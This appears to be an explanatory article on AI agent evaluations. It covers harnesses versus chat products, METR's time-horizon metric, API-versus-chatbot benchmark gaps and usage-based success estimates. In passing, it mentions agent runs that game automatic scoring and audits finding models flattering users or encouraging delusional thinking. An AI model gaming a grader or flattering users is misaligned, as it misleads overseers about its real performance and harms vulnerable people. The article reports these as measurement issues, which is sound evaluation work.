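# Agent systems and chat products in evaluations of autonomous task completion

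## Model, harness and chat product: three things a score can describe

An evaluation of autonomous task completion gives an AI system a task to do without human help, then checks the result. The tasks are usually computer work, such as fixing a bug, converting a data file or training a small machine-learning model. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and forecasters extrapolate from them. The scores also feed into safety decisions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that many leading developers have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to decide what precautions a model needs.

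Most of these scores carry a model's name, which is a little misleading because a model cannot repair anything on its own. A *model* is the trained network at a stated version and reasoning setting, without any software around it. It takes in text, and often images, and produces text. A person or other software has to open the files, run the tests and decide when to stop. The *harness*, which many papers call a "scaffold", is the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and context, runs its actions and ends the work. An *agent system* is one model running in one harness, able to take many actions in a row without a person.

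A *chat product* is a consumer or business application, such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai, in which a person converses with a model through software layers that the provider controls. Outside software, including most benchmarks, instead calls the model through an *API*, a programming interface. So a score reported for "Claude" or "GPT" might describe a model, a model combined with other software, or a chat product.

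### One failing test, three setups

Suppose a small Python library for handling dates fails one of its tests because adding a month to 31 January returns a date that does not exist. The fault is in a helper file that two other functions also use.

In the simplest setup, a person pastes the failing test and the function it calls into a chat window and asks for a fix. The model replies once, with a patch. The person didn't paste the helper file, so the model has to assume what it contains, though the patch may still be right. If an evaluator then applies the patch and runs the tests, the score measures how often a first attempt succeeds with the material the person chose to include.

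Suppose the person stays in the conversation, applies the patch, runs the tests and pastes the error message back. The message mentions the helper file, so the person pastes that in too. The second patch fixes the date test but breaks another function. The person pastes in the new error, and the third patch passes all the tests. The model wrote every line of the repair, but the person found the right file, ran the code, picked the relevant lines out of a long printout and judged when the job was finished. A less careful person would have stopped at the second patch, with the original test passing and a new bug in the library. *Measured autonomy* is how much of a task a system completes in an evaluation without human help, so this conversation scores low even though the repair is good.

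An agent system gets the same repository and one instruction. Without further human input, it lists the directory, reads the test, searches for the function, opens the helper file, edits it, runs the tests, edits again after the second failure and submits. The person's former work is now split between the model, which chooses which file to open, and the harness, which runs the commands and returns the output to the model.

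All three setups could produce an identical patch. An evaluator who looks only at the patch cannot tell which setup produced it, but the setups support quite different conclusions about what would happen without human supervision.

### The agent loop

One attempt by one system at one task is a *run*. Inside a run, each response from the model is a *turn*, and most turns contain a request to use a tool. The harness drives the run by repeating a short cycle:

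1. It assembles the context: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the task, and the record of what has happened so far.
2. It calls the model with that context, usually through an API.
3. It parses the reply, looking for a tool call, which is a piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs (run this command, replace these lines in this file).
4. It executes the call, typically inside an isolated machine set up for the task.
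5. It adds the result to the record, whether that is a file's contents, a test report or an error message.
6. It stops if the model has submitted an answer or the run has hit a limit. Otherwise it goes back to the start.

Work on the date library might take a dozen turns. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to send it the record again at each turn. The next reply can't draw on anything the harness leaves out of the context. If the harness cuts off a test report before the line that names the helper file, for example, the model may look for the problem in the wrong place.

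The limit in the last step is often a *token budget*, the most text a system may process in a run, counted in tokens (word pieces). An agent system that would have found the fault on its fifteenth turn scores zero if the budget runs out on the twelfth. The results list this failure under the model's name, even though the evaluator set the budget.

The way a harness parses a model's output can also determine whether a run succeeds. Suppose a harness accepts edits only as exact replacements of existing lines, and a model was trained mostly to rewrite whole files. The harness will keep rejecting its edits. A second model trained mostly to make exact replacements would have little trouble in the same harness, though the two might be equally good at finding bugs. The part of a score that comes from how well a particular model suits a particular harness is the *model-harness interaction*. To keep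 a bad match from hiding a model's ability, evaluators adjust prompts, tools and budgets to get the best performance they can. This is called *elicitation*, and two laboratories can put very different amounts of effort into it for the same model.

Early results on *SWE-bench* show how much a harness can change a model's score. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues released the benchmark in October 2023, with 2,294 tasks built from real bug reports and feature requests in twelve Python repositories. In their baseline, a search program retrieved some files, the model received them with the report and wrote a patch in a single reply, and the repository's own tests were run to check whether the patch worked. The best model tested this way, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. In 2024 the same research group published *SWE-agent*, a harness with commands for searching, viewing and editing files. GPT-4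 Turbo resolved 12.47% of the tasks in this harness, against 1.31% with retrieved files and a single reply. These models are old and the percentages are of historical interest only, but they show that GPT-4 Turbo's single-reply score was a poor guide to what the same network could do.

### A product's name does not identify the setup

Chat products no longer offer only conversation, because some now run the agent loop too. In May 2025 OpenAI added Codex, a coding agent that works on a copy of a user's repository in the cloud, to ChatGPT, and in July it added an agent mode with a browser and a command line. In September Anthropic gave Claude.ai a computer environment for running code and creating files. A user of either application can paste in the date function and get one reply, or hand over the whole job and come back later.

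"We tested ChatGPT" therefore does not specify which of the three setups produced the result. A tester who used one reply with no tools measured something close to the 2023 SWE-bench baseline. If the tester switched on an agent mode, they measured an agent system with the provider's own harness, which the provider can change without notice.

Model names can also be ambiguous. The results page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists GPT-5.3-Codex among the models METR has measured and "Codex" among the harnesses it can run a model in. A headline that credits a result to "Codex" could therefore mean the model or the harness.

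### The 50% time horizon

METR's page is also the source of probably the most quoted number in the field, the *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which a system is predicted to succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues introduced it to put results on a common scale, because ordinary benchmark percentages are hard to compare. When a test saturates and a harder one replaces it, a score of 40% on the new test has no obvious relation to 90% on the old one.

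The method starts by timing people on a set of tasks, originally 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A person takes about 3 seconds to pick out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with the rules to be inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a trading simulator to run on graphics hardware takes 8 hours. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average.

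Agent systems then try the same tasks. METR makes six independent runs at each one, scores them automatically, and has people review any run that appears to have gamed the scoring. For each system it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, p(t) is the predicted chance of success, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the prediction is one half for any β. The curve uses the logarithm of time, so an increase from 10 to 20 minutes counts the same as one from 10 to 20 hours.

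METR's page lists GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which for GPT-5 would mean about 27 minutes and implies a β of about 0.86. With those values, the formula gives a predicted success rate of 67% on a one-hour task and 25% on an eight-hour task. A success on an eight-hour task is therefore consistent with a two-hour horizon, and so is a failure on a 27-minute task, which the formula predicts one time in five.

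Those percentages are averages over tasks that differ a great deal. According to METR, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the GPT-5 system succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. For most two-hour tasks, then, running the system again would probably give the same result.

People also misread the hours, which measure how difficult the work is. A system often finishes a "two-hour" task several times faster. METR's human testers were skilled but, like new hires, unfamiliar with each task, so their times don't represent those of someone who knows the code. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Two hours of contractor time could therefore correspond to 7 to 24 minutes for a maintainer.

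METR's time horizon describes the agent system. The chart labels each point with a model's name and plots it by the model's release date, but every point comes from a model in a harness, with a limit on tokens and time. Before the test, METR chooses a harness for each model through trials on a small development set (Claude Code and Codex are among the options) and fixes failures that look spurious. This serious effort at elicitation makes the horizon a fair estimate of what the model can do in a decent harness. The estimate does not apply to the same model answering once in a chat window.

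### The current figures and the top of the scale

In April 2026, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, read the chart as showing about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The GPT-5 figure is most of an hour longer than the one used above. The model had not changed, but METR had since enlarged its task set and recalculated the horizons.

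The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because locating the point where success falls to one half with a logistic curve requires plenty of tasks on both sides of it, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) conceded when introducing the set that relatively few of its tasks were beyond the latest models. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon for Mythos Preview at 4 hours, but argues that horizons estimated from real use inside AI companies are far shorter. If the 50% horizon were still five times the 80% horizon,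 it would be about 20 hours, which is above METR's 16-hour limit.

With so few hard tasks left, the estimates depend more on choices made in the analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one statistical setting lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. The shape of the curve also matters, because the same two adjustable numbers, h and β, have to fit both the easy and the hard tasks. METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the metric's limitations that, as a result, a system's 80% horizon can fall when the system improves on very hard tasks.

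A more basic doubt is whether difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks without assuming this, and found that difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is then much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look identical on the chart.

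The human times are also less certain than the chart suggests. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and the average leaves out the failures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) took the failed attempts into account and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which measures the speed of progress, was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation.

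METR has since extended the scale in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. The revision adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to grade. The researchers judged none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Longer tasks alone would not have fixed the top of the scale, because a proposed evaluation can be graded only by a reader's opinion, unlike the date library, which has a test that passes or fails.

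These errors affect comparisons between setups less than their size suggests. When two harnesses run the same model on the same tasks, both horizons depend on the same human times, so a mistake in those times shifts both together and leaves most of the gap between them intact. The errors don't cancel this way when comparing one laboratory's "12 hours" with another's "9 hours", because the two figures come from different tasks, harnesses and budgets.

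## The same model reached through a chat product

A developer with the broken date library could paste the failing test into ChatGPT, or send the same text to OpenAI's API and request the model of the same name. Evaluators mostly use the API because a script can send thousands of questions and collect the answers. Most other people use the chat product. Anyone who uses an API score to judge ChatGPT therefore assumes that the model performs the same way in both, and hardly anybody had tested that assumption on a large scale until 2026.

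### What lies between the user and the model

A message typed into a chat product passes through several pieces of the provider's software before it reaches the model, and the reply passes through more of them on the way back. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, divide the path into nine layers, which come to roughly this:

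| Layer | What it can do in a chat product | What an outsider can see or set |
|---|---|---|
| Input handling | Reformat the message before sending it on | The text as typed |
| Routing | Pick a model or a trial feature according to the account, the subscription or chance | The subscription and the name in the menu |
| Memory and personal settings | Add custom instructions and earlier conversations | On and off switches for the visible features |
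| Hidden system prompt | Put the provider's standing instructions ahead of the message | Copies in public circulation, possibly out of date |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Fix how random the wording is and how long the model reasons | A coarse choice of mode; finer controls in the API |
| Servers | Queue, group and cache requests | Nothing |
| Model version | Replace the network behind a name | The name |
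| Tools | Start a web search or run code | Usually a switch, sometimes none |
| Output processing | Filter the reply, add citations and format it | The finished reply |

Some of these layers would change the work on the date library in small ways. If the product's memory includes a note that the user has to use an old version of Python, the patch may be different. Given a standing instruction to be brief, the model may leave out the explanation of why 31 January caused the problem. Tools can change much more, since a chat product that runs code without waiting for the user already works much like an agent system.

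An outside tester comparing a chat product with the API can hold the input and personal settings constant by sending plain text and turning off memory. The tester can also roughly imitate the product's system prompt and reasoning settings through the API. But the tester can't see the servers, the exact model version or any unannounced routing, and so can't rule them out as the cause of a difference between the two.

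A request to the API also goes through the provider's login checks and servers before it reaches the model, and the provider can attach the same model name to a new version. Comparing the API with the chat product therefore means comparing two stacks of software, of which the API's is shorter.

### Short questions with the tools off

Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues put identical questions to seven systems through both the chat product and the API. The systems were GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT; Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude; and 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes in Gemini. For each, they chose the API model that most closely matched the name in the product's menu. Newer models have since overtaken all seven.

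The questions came from nine benchmarks. Six are standard tests of school science, arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge, and for these the group used 858 items that an earlier project had selected as the most informative of 28,659. BBQ tests for social stereotypes in a system's answers, and AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge. AITA uses posts from people asking whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. Each post has a second version that reverses the moral roles, and a system loses a point if it takes the writer's side both times.

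The experiment does not test autonomous work, because each question gets a single reply and the model has nothing to open or run. This leaves out most of the differences between a chat product and a harness. The result is easier to interpret as a consequence, because any consistent gap must come from the remaining layers or from a difference in the model itself.

Keeping everything else equal was difficult. The group asked each question five times, each time in a new chat and a fresh browser profile, using paid accounts with memory and chat history turned off. They disabled the tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Web search couldn't be turned off in Gemini, so they added an instruction not to use it, which is a weaker control. Because providers update their products without notice, the testing software waited until every browser and API session had the question loaded, then submitted it in all of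 them within seconds. The group removed the formatting from the chat replies and scored the chat and API answers with the same program. A manual check of 1,280 gradings agreed with the program on 98.7%.

All seven systems scored higher through the API than through the chat product, by 3.4 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. Using GPT 5.4 through ChatGPT instead of the API lowered its score about as much as going back to GPT 5.3 would, since the two versions differed by 4.5 points on average through the API.

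The gap behind that average varied widely between benchmarks. On AITA the chat products scored about 12 points lower, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 72.6% to 44.2%. On the science questions the difference was under half a point. Without AITA the average gap would be about 2.4 points. AITA measures flattery more than knowledge, and it's plausible that a product's instructions about tone affect flattery more than they affect arithmetic. Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, 42 had a statistically significant gap. The chat product did better in two of those, both with GPT 5.3 Instant.

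The strangest result is on WinoGrande, a common-sense test that asks which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in ChatGPT, where guessing would score about 50%. It also often answered the same question differently across attempts.

Chat products were generally less repeatable than the API. The group measured how often two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong, and found 96.9% agreement through the API and 94.8% in the chat products. Disagreements rose by about two thirds, from 3.1% of pairs through the API to 5.2% in the chat products. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, they rose from 3.5% to 9.1%. One attempt per question is therefore less reliable evidence about a chat product than about an API model.

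A buyer may care more about which system ranks highest than about the exact scores. Wang and colleagues compared the API and chat-product rankings using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, it was only 0.11. GPT 5.4 Thinking ranked second through the API and sixth in the chat products, while Gemini 3 Flash in fast mode moved from sixth to second. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96. A buyer can therefore still use an API leaderboard to identify chat products whose scores are far apart, but it is a poor guide to the order of systems that differ by a point or two.

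### Rebuilding the chat product through the API

Wang and colleagues tested whether evaluators could close the gap by copying the chat product's settings into their API requests. For five of the seven systems, they found public copies of the hidden system prompt, added them to the requests and ran the benchmarks again. Repeatability fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat products' 94.8%, so the hidden instructions probably explain much of the extra inconsistency. The accuracy gap barely changed, going from 6.5 points to 6.4. These figures ignore the direction of each difference, so they are larger than the 3.4-point average. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the real prompts could explain more.

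They also varied the two sampling settings that control how random each word choice is, using four models and two benchmarks. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of the eight comparisons. Varying the amount of reasoning had an effect in one of eight comparisons, changing GPT 5.4's accuracy by 2.2 points.

Settings don't explain the gap in the cases the group tested, but the group varied them only on BBQ and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible end to a passage. The largest gaps were on AITA and WinoGrande, and settings could still explain those. GPT 5.4's 19-point drop on WinoGrande is about what one would expect if ChatGPT cut the reasoning short on questions that look easy, but the group didn't vary the reasoning on that benchmark. The system-prompt test also left out Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the biggest single gap in the study.

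Nobody outside the providers can confirm that both routes lead to the same model. If a provider serves a cheaper variant in its chat product under the same name, part of the 3.4-point difference comes from the model rather than the software around it. Testers who use only the API have a similar worry. In an interview for Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), the founders of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis describe a "mystery shopper policy" of registering accounts away from the company's own domain and repeating their tests incognito, in case a laboratory gives a known evaluator a different model from the one it sells to the public.

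The cause of the difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to separate the model's contribution to a score from the software's, but hardly to ChatGPT users, who get the product as it is. The 3.4-point figure applies only to seven products compared with their nearest documented API configurations, on one subscription level per provider.

### Audits in which the gap changes direction

Three smaller audits from 2026 suggest that no fixed correction, such as subtracting three or four points, would convert API scores into chat scores, because which of the two is higher depends on the model, the task and even the month.

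*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied whether ChatGPT encourages delusional thinking. The study ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, starting from 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, mania and home-made science. The open model Kimi K2 played the user. For the chat product, research assistants copied each message into ChatGPT by hand, and two people graded every reply for behaviour such as flattery, escalation or pushing back.

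The graders recorded nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference and behaved slightly worse in ChatGPT. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, while through the API the ratio works out to roughly six to one or more. A tester who used only the API would thus have overestimated how much the newer model had improved.

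OpenAI's documentation presents the two API models in this study as a way to evaluate how the chat versions behave, which makes the mismatch more awkward. Kirgis and colleagues also found that one API model completely reversed its behaviour between two tests two months apart. They ran 14 conversations per condition and the graders agreed only moderately, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. The group also reached the API through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, stopped using OpenRouter in their own audit because its results differed by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale from those of the providers' own APIs. Some of the gap for GPT-4o may therefore come from OpenRouter.

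Scarso and colleagues asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about migration and genetics from 0 to 100. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast rated it 75 through the API, but 13 of 15 attempts on the web returned 0. Three months earlier, its API and web ratings had been within about three points of each other. Gemini 3 Pro rated the claim 36 on the web and 15 through the API, while GPT-4.1, in an earlier round, rated it 13 on the web and 35 through the API. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a rating in all 15 web attempts and answered 25 every time through the API.

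One of the hidden layers changed during the same audit. In late October 2025, Grok 4 on the web gave the claim scores ranging from 10 to 92. By the second week of November, it scored the claim between 70 and 75 every time, with no documented change of version. Its average score through the API stayed at about 25 throughout, so an evaluator using only the API would have missed the change. This is good evidence that a provider can alter a chat product without altering the API model, but a single question with few web runs is little evidence of Grok's general ability.

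On ordinary benchmarks, whether ChatGPT or the API is more accurate can also depend on whether web search is on. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, asked GPT-5.3 Instant 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench three times through each route, with web search on and off. With search off, ChatGPT was 2.8 points less accurate than the API on BBQ and 2.6 points less accurate on SafetyBench. Turning search on lowered accuracy on both routes, but on SafetyBench the API's accuracy fell further, leaving ChatGPT more accurate, at 84.4% compared with 80.6%.

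Their BBQ result also conflicts with that of Wang and colleagues, who found that GPT 5.3 Instant did 2.5 points *better* in ChatGPT than through the API on the same benchmark, using the same API model name. The two groups drew different samples of questions. Wang and colleagues also used paid accounts with personal features off, while Encarnación and colleagues used ChatGPT without logging in. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and a gap that reverses with such ordinary changes in method is probably too small to support strong conclusions.

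Much of the difference between single answers is also random. On BBQ without search, two attempts through the API disagreed 8.9% of the time, two attempts in ChatGPT disagreed 10% of the time, and one attempt from each disagreed 13% of the time. Switching routes adds about three percentage points to the 9–10% disagreement between attempts through the same route.

The two routes differed much more in the sources they cited. Of all the web addresses cited for a given question, only about 4% were cited by both routes, and of the sites, only 7% were. An evaluator who scored only the final answers would miss this, since the two routes often gave the same answer with different evidence. In a task such as writing a referenced report, the citations are part of the output, and testing through the API can't replace checking them in the chat product.

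### Long pieces of work with the tools on

These experiments all test replies to questions or to a conversation partner. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* allows a comparison on office work that ends in a finished file, which is much closer to autonomous task completion. The leaderboard uses 220 tasks from OpenAI's GDPval, a collection drawn from 44 occupations. One example task on the current version of the page, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, is to produce a touring band's stage plan as a one-page PDF, with icons for every microphone, amplifier and monitor, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Even a good description of the plan in a chat window would not complete this task.

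Artificial Analysis normally runs the models in its own open-source harness, which it introduced with the benchmark on 10 December 2025. According to Artificial Analysis' *Stirrup* (2025), the harness borrows its handling of tools and context from products such as Claude Code and lets the model decide how to approach a task. It provides web search, code execution and tools for reading and writing documents, and it summarises the record when a run gets too long for the model's context. Latent Space reports that in the benchmark's first version, a run could last up to 100 turns and Gemini 3 Pro acted as judge.

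The judge sees two anonymous submissions for the same task and picks the better one. Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, where the difference between two ratings gives an expected win rate:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the lead in rating points. With no lead the rate is 50%, and every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten.

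On 3 June 2026 the leaderboard also carried ratings for five chat products. The entry for Perplexity Pro names no model, so it has no counterpart. The other four name a model that also has a rating in Stirrup:

| Chat product | Rating | Same model in Stirrup | Rating | Gap | Expected win rate for Stirrup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro, Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 1319 | Opus 4.5, reasoning | 1452 | 133 | 68% |
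| ChatGPT Plus, 5.1 Thinking, extended thinking | 1149 | GPT-5.1, high | 1227 | 78 | 61% |
| Google AI Pro, thinking with 3 Pro | 972 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, high | 1184 | 212 | 77% |
| SuperGrok, Grok 4 | 882 | Grok 4 | 989 | 107 | 65% |

If the judge compared a stage plan from Claude Pro with one from the same model in Stirrup, the formula predicts that it would prefer the Stirrup plan about two times in three. This prediction is based on each system's record against many opponents, not on a count of direct contests between the two. It doesn't measure how often either system succeeds, so both plans might be usable, or neither might be.

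All four gaps favour Stirrup, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison doesn't isolate the product's layers, which Wang and colleagues tried to do, because a chat product with its tools on is itself a harness. Claude Pro and Stirrup give the model different instructions, tools and limits, so each row of the table compares two complete systems whose models share a name. Stirrup also has some advantage because the company that built it chose the tasks and the judge.

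### How much weight the paired ratings can bear

The chat products' ratings have margins of error of roughly 40 points either way, against about 25 for the same models in Stirrup. None of the four pairs of intervals overlap, but for ChatGPT they come within 13 points of each other. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the true gap for ChatGPT is plausibly anywhere from 30 to 125 points, an expected win rate of 54% to 67% for the model in Stirrup. For Claude the range is about 88 to 181 points, or 62% to 74%. These ranges overlap a good deal, so we can't conclude from the table that Claude loses more than ChatGPT does by running in its own product.

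Reasoning effort is another possible explanation, because "extended thinking" in a chat menu may not correspond to "high" in the API. On the leaderboard, GPT-5.1 in Stirrup scored 1227 at high effort and 1000 with reasoning off, a difference of 227 points. A moderate mismatch in effort could therefore produce the whole 78-point gap for ChatGPT.

Lower reasoning effort is a much less likely explanation for the other two products where a similar check is possible. Opus 4.5 scored 1419 in Stirrup even with reasoning off, 100 points above Claude Pro with extended thinking on. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1167 in Stirrup at low effort, only 17 points below its score at high effort and 195 above the rating for Google AI Pro. Something other than reasoning effort must have lowered those two products' ratings, unless the products were running a different version of the model. Weaker tools for producing files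 may be one cause, but the ratings alone can't confirm it.

Choosing the wrong model within a product could lower a user's results more than any of this. In Stirrup, GPT-5.5 scored 1769 at its highest effort setting, while GPT-5.5 Instant scored 1141. That 628-point gap gives Instant an expected win rate of about 3% against GPT-5.5. Encarnación and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave logged-out visitors GPT-5.3 Instant, the predecessor of GPT-5.5 Instant. A casual test of "ChatGPT" on office work could therefore produce far worse results than the table suggests because the tester accepted the default model.

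Providers have also changed the models and tools in these chat products since the tests. The four named models date from between July and November 2025, so Artificial Analysis probably tested the products around the time the benchmark launched. Its page already had a chart of them in early March 2026. The current leaderboard has no chatbot chart, and its scale is now fixed by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 1600. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, runs in Stirrup now have a limit of 250 turns, and a panel of three models has taken over the judging. Because of these changes, a rating of 1452 from June would not represent the same level of performance as the same rating today.

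The most serious gap in the evidence is the lack of detail about how Artificial Analysis tested the chat products. The June leaderboard lists the subscription and mode for each product, but not whether a person uploaded the reference files and downloaded the results, which of the product's tools were on, or what happened when a product replied with a question. In the current Stirrup runs, the instructions tell the model that it cannot talk to the user and should make reasonable assumptions. A chat product gets no such instruction unless the tester types one. If a product responded to the request for a stage plan by asking where the drummer sits, and the tester took that first reply as the submission, the judge would have had no file to evaluate.

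## The person who steers the work and the check that accepts it

A person using a chat product does several jobs that an agent benchmark leaves to the system or settles in advance, and each of them affects the success rate. For example, a chat product asked for a stage plan may ask where the drummer sits, and a user who knows the band can reply. In an agent benchmark there is usually nobody to ask, and a program decides whether the result passes.

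When users choose which tasks to give a system, its success rate usually rises. A developer who has watched a model ruin two database migrations stops giving it migrations, which prevents further failures of that kind. A benchmark gives every system the same tasks, including ones a sensible user would have done themselves.

A user can make a chat product more likely to complete a task by splitting the work into stages. For example, a user repairing a date library can first ask which function adds the month, check the answer, and only then ask for a fix. An agent system has to work out those stages itself, and nobody checks the first before it starts the second.

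People also supply facts that the model lacks, such as which version of Python the library has to support. In a benchmark, the evaluator gives some of this help in advance by writing a full description of the task, setting up the machine and providing any passwords. Real requests are often vaguer, so in this respect a benchmark can overstate how well a system would work in use.

A user's corrections can raise or lower the score. In the earlier example, pasting back the right error message made the repair succeed, but a user who misreads the message can send the model to the wrong file. The decision to accept the work can also affect the score in either direction, because a careless user can accept a patch that breaks another function and a strict one can reject a patch that passes every test. A program applies the same rule each time, but only to what its tests cover.

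### Twenty steps at 95% each

Some invented numbers show how much correction could be worth. Suppose a job has 20 steps, an agent system gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance of finishing the job is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. If a person watches and repairs four errors in five, a lasting error occurs in only 1% of steps, and the chance of success rises to about 82%. In general,

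chance of success = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

where e is the error rate per step, c is the share of errors the person repairs and n is the number of steps. The model is the same in both cases, yet one result looks like a system that usually fails and the other like one that usually works.

The formula assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that an error at one step tells you nothing about the chance of an error at any other. It also assumes that the person is equally likely to catch every error and never does any harm. Real work breaks all of these assumptions, and the results change a good deal:

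| Assumption | Agent system alone | With the person |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, 95% right | 36% | 82% |
| Half of all jobs carry no risk of error; in the rest, each step is 90% right | 56% | 83% |
| The system finds and repairs half of its own errors | 60% | 90% |
| The person also spoils 1 correct step in 100 | 36% | 67% |

In the second row, steps are still right 95% of the time on average, but the errors are concentrated in the hard jobs. The system alone then does much better than the simple formula predicts, and the person adds 27 points instead of 46. This row is probably more realistic, since METR found that its GPT-5 system always succeeded at some two-hour tasks and always failed at others. The third row is for an agent system that runs the tests and reads the errors, as most coding agents do.

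The last row shows that supervision can also do harm. Wrongly "correcting" one good step in a hundred lowers the result by 15 points, about a third of the person's original contribution.

Error correction may also be concentrated among some users. If four users in five repaired every error and the fifth repaired none, the average success rate would be 87%, but the fifth user's jobs would still fail nearly two-thirds of the time.

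### Two hours, 3.5 hours and 19 hours

Anthropic's usage data may measure the person's contribution less directly than it first appears to. The January 2026 edition of the *Economic Index* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records from one week in November 2025. Most of them used Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to a shorter summary (Anthropic, 2026). Claude estimated from the transcripts how long each job would have taken a person working alone and whether the model had succeeded. Anthropic then grouped the jobs using O*NET, a catalogue of the tasks that make up American occupations, and fitted a straight line to the success rates.

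On the API, success fell from around 60% for jobs under an hour to roughly 45% for those over five hours, and the trend line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success declined much more slowly, and the trend line reached 50% at about 19 hours. METR's horizon for the same model was about 2 hours.

It is tempting to read these as three measurements of one model, with the extra hours on Claude.ai being what a person adds. But the three figures differ in almost everything else as well:

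| | METR's tests | Anthropic's API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success at | About 2 hours | 3.5 hours | About 19 hours |
| Who chose the tasks | METR | API customers | Users |
| What counts as one attempt | A whole run | One prompt and its reply | A whole conversation |
| Who judged success | Automatic scoring, with people reviewing suspicious runs | Claude | Claude |
| Source of the human times | Mostly timed attempts | Claude's estimates | Claude's estimates |

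Selection alone could explain much of the gap. Users bring Claude the long jobs they expect it to manage, while METR's task set includes long jobs whether or not anyone expects success. Anthropic notes that selection could even hide progress, because people may give a better model harder versions of the same kind of job.

The API figure has a separate problem. API requests are not linked to one another, so Anthropic could analyse only single exchanges, some from the middle of a longer session. An agent system that spends a dozen turns on the date library would leave a dozen separate records. If its second edit broke another function, a judge who saw only that exchange might record a failure even though the run succeeded.

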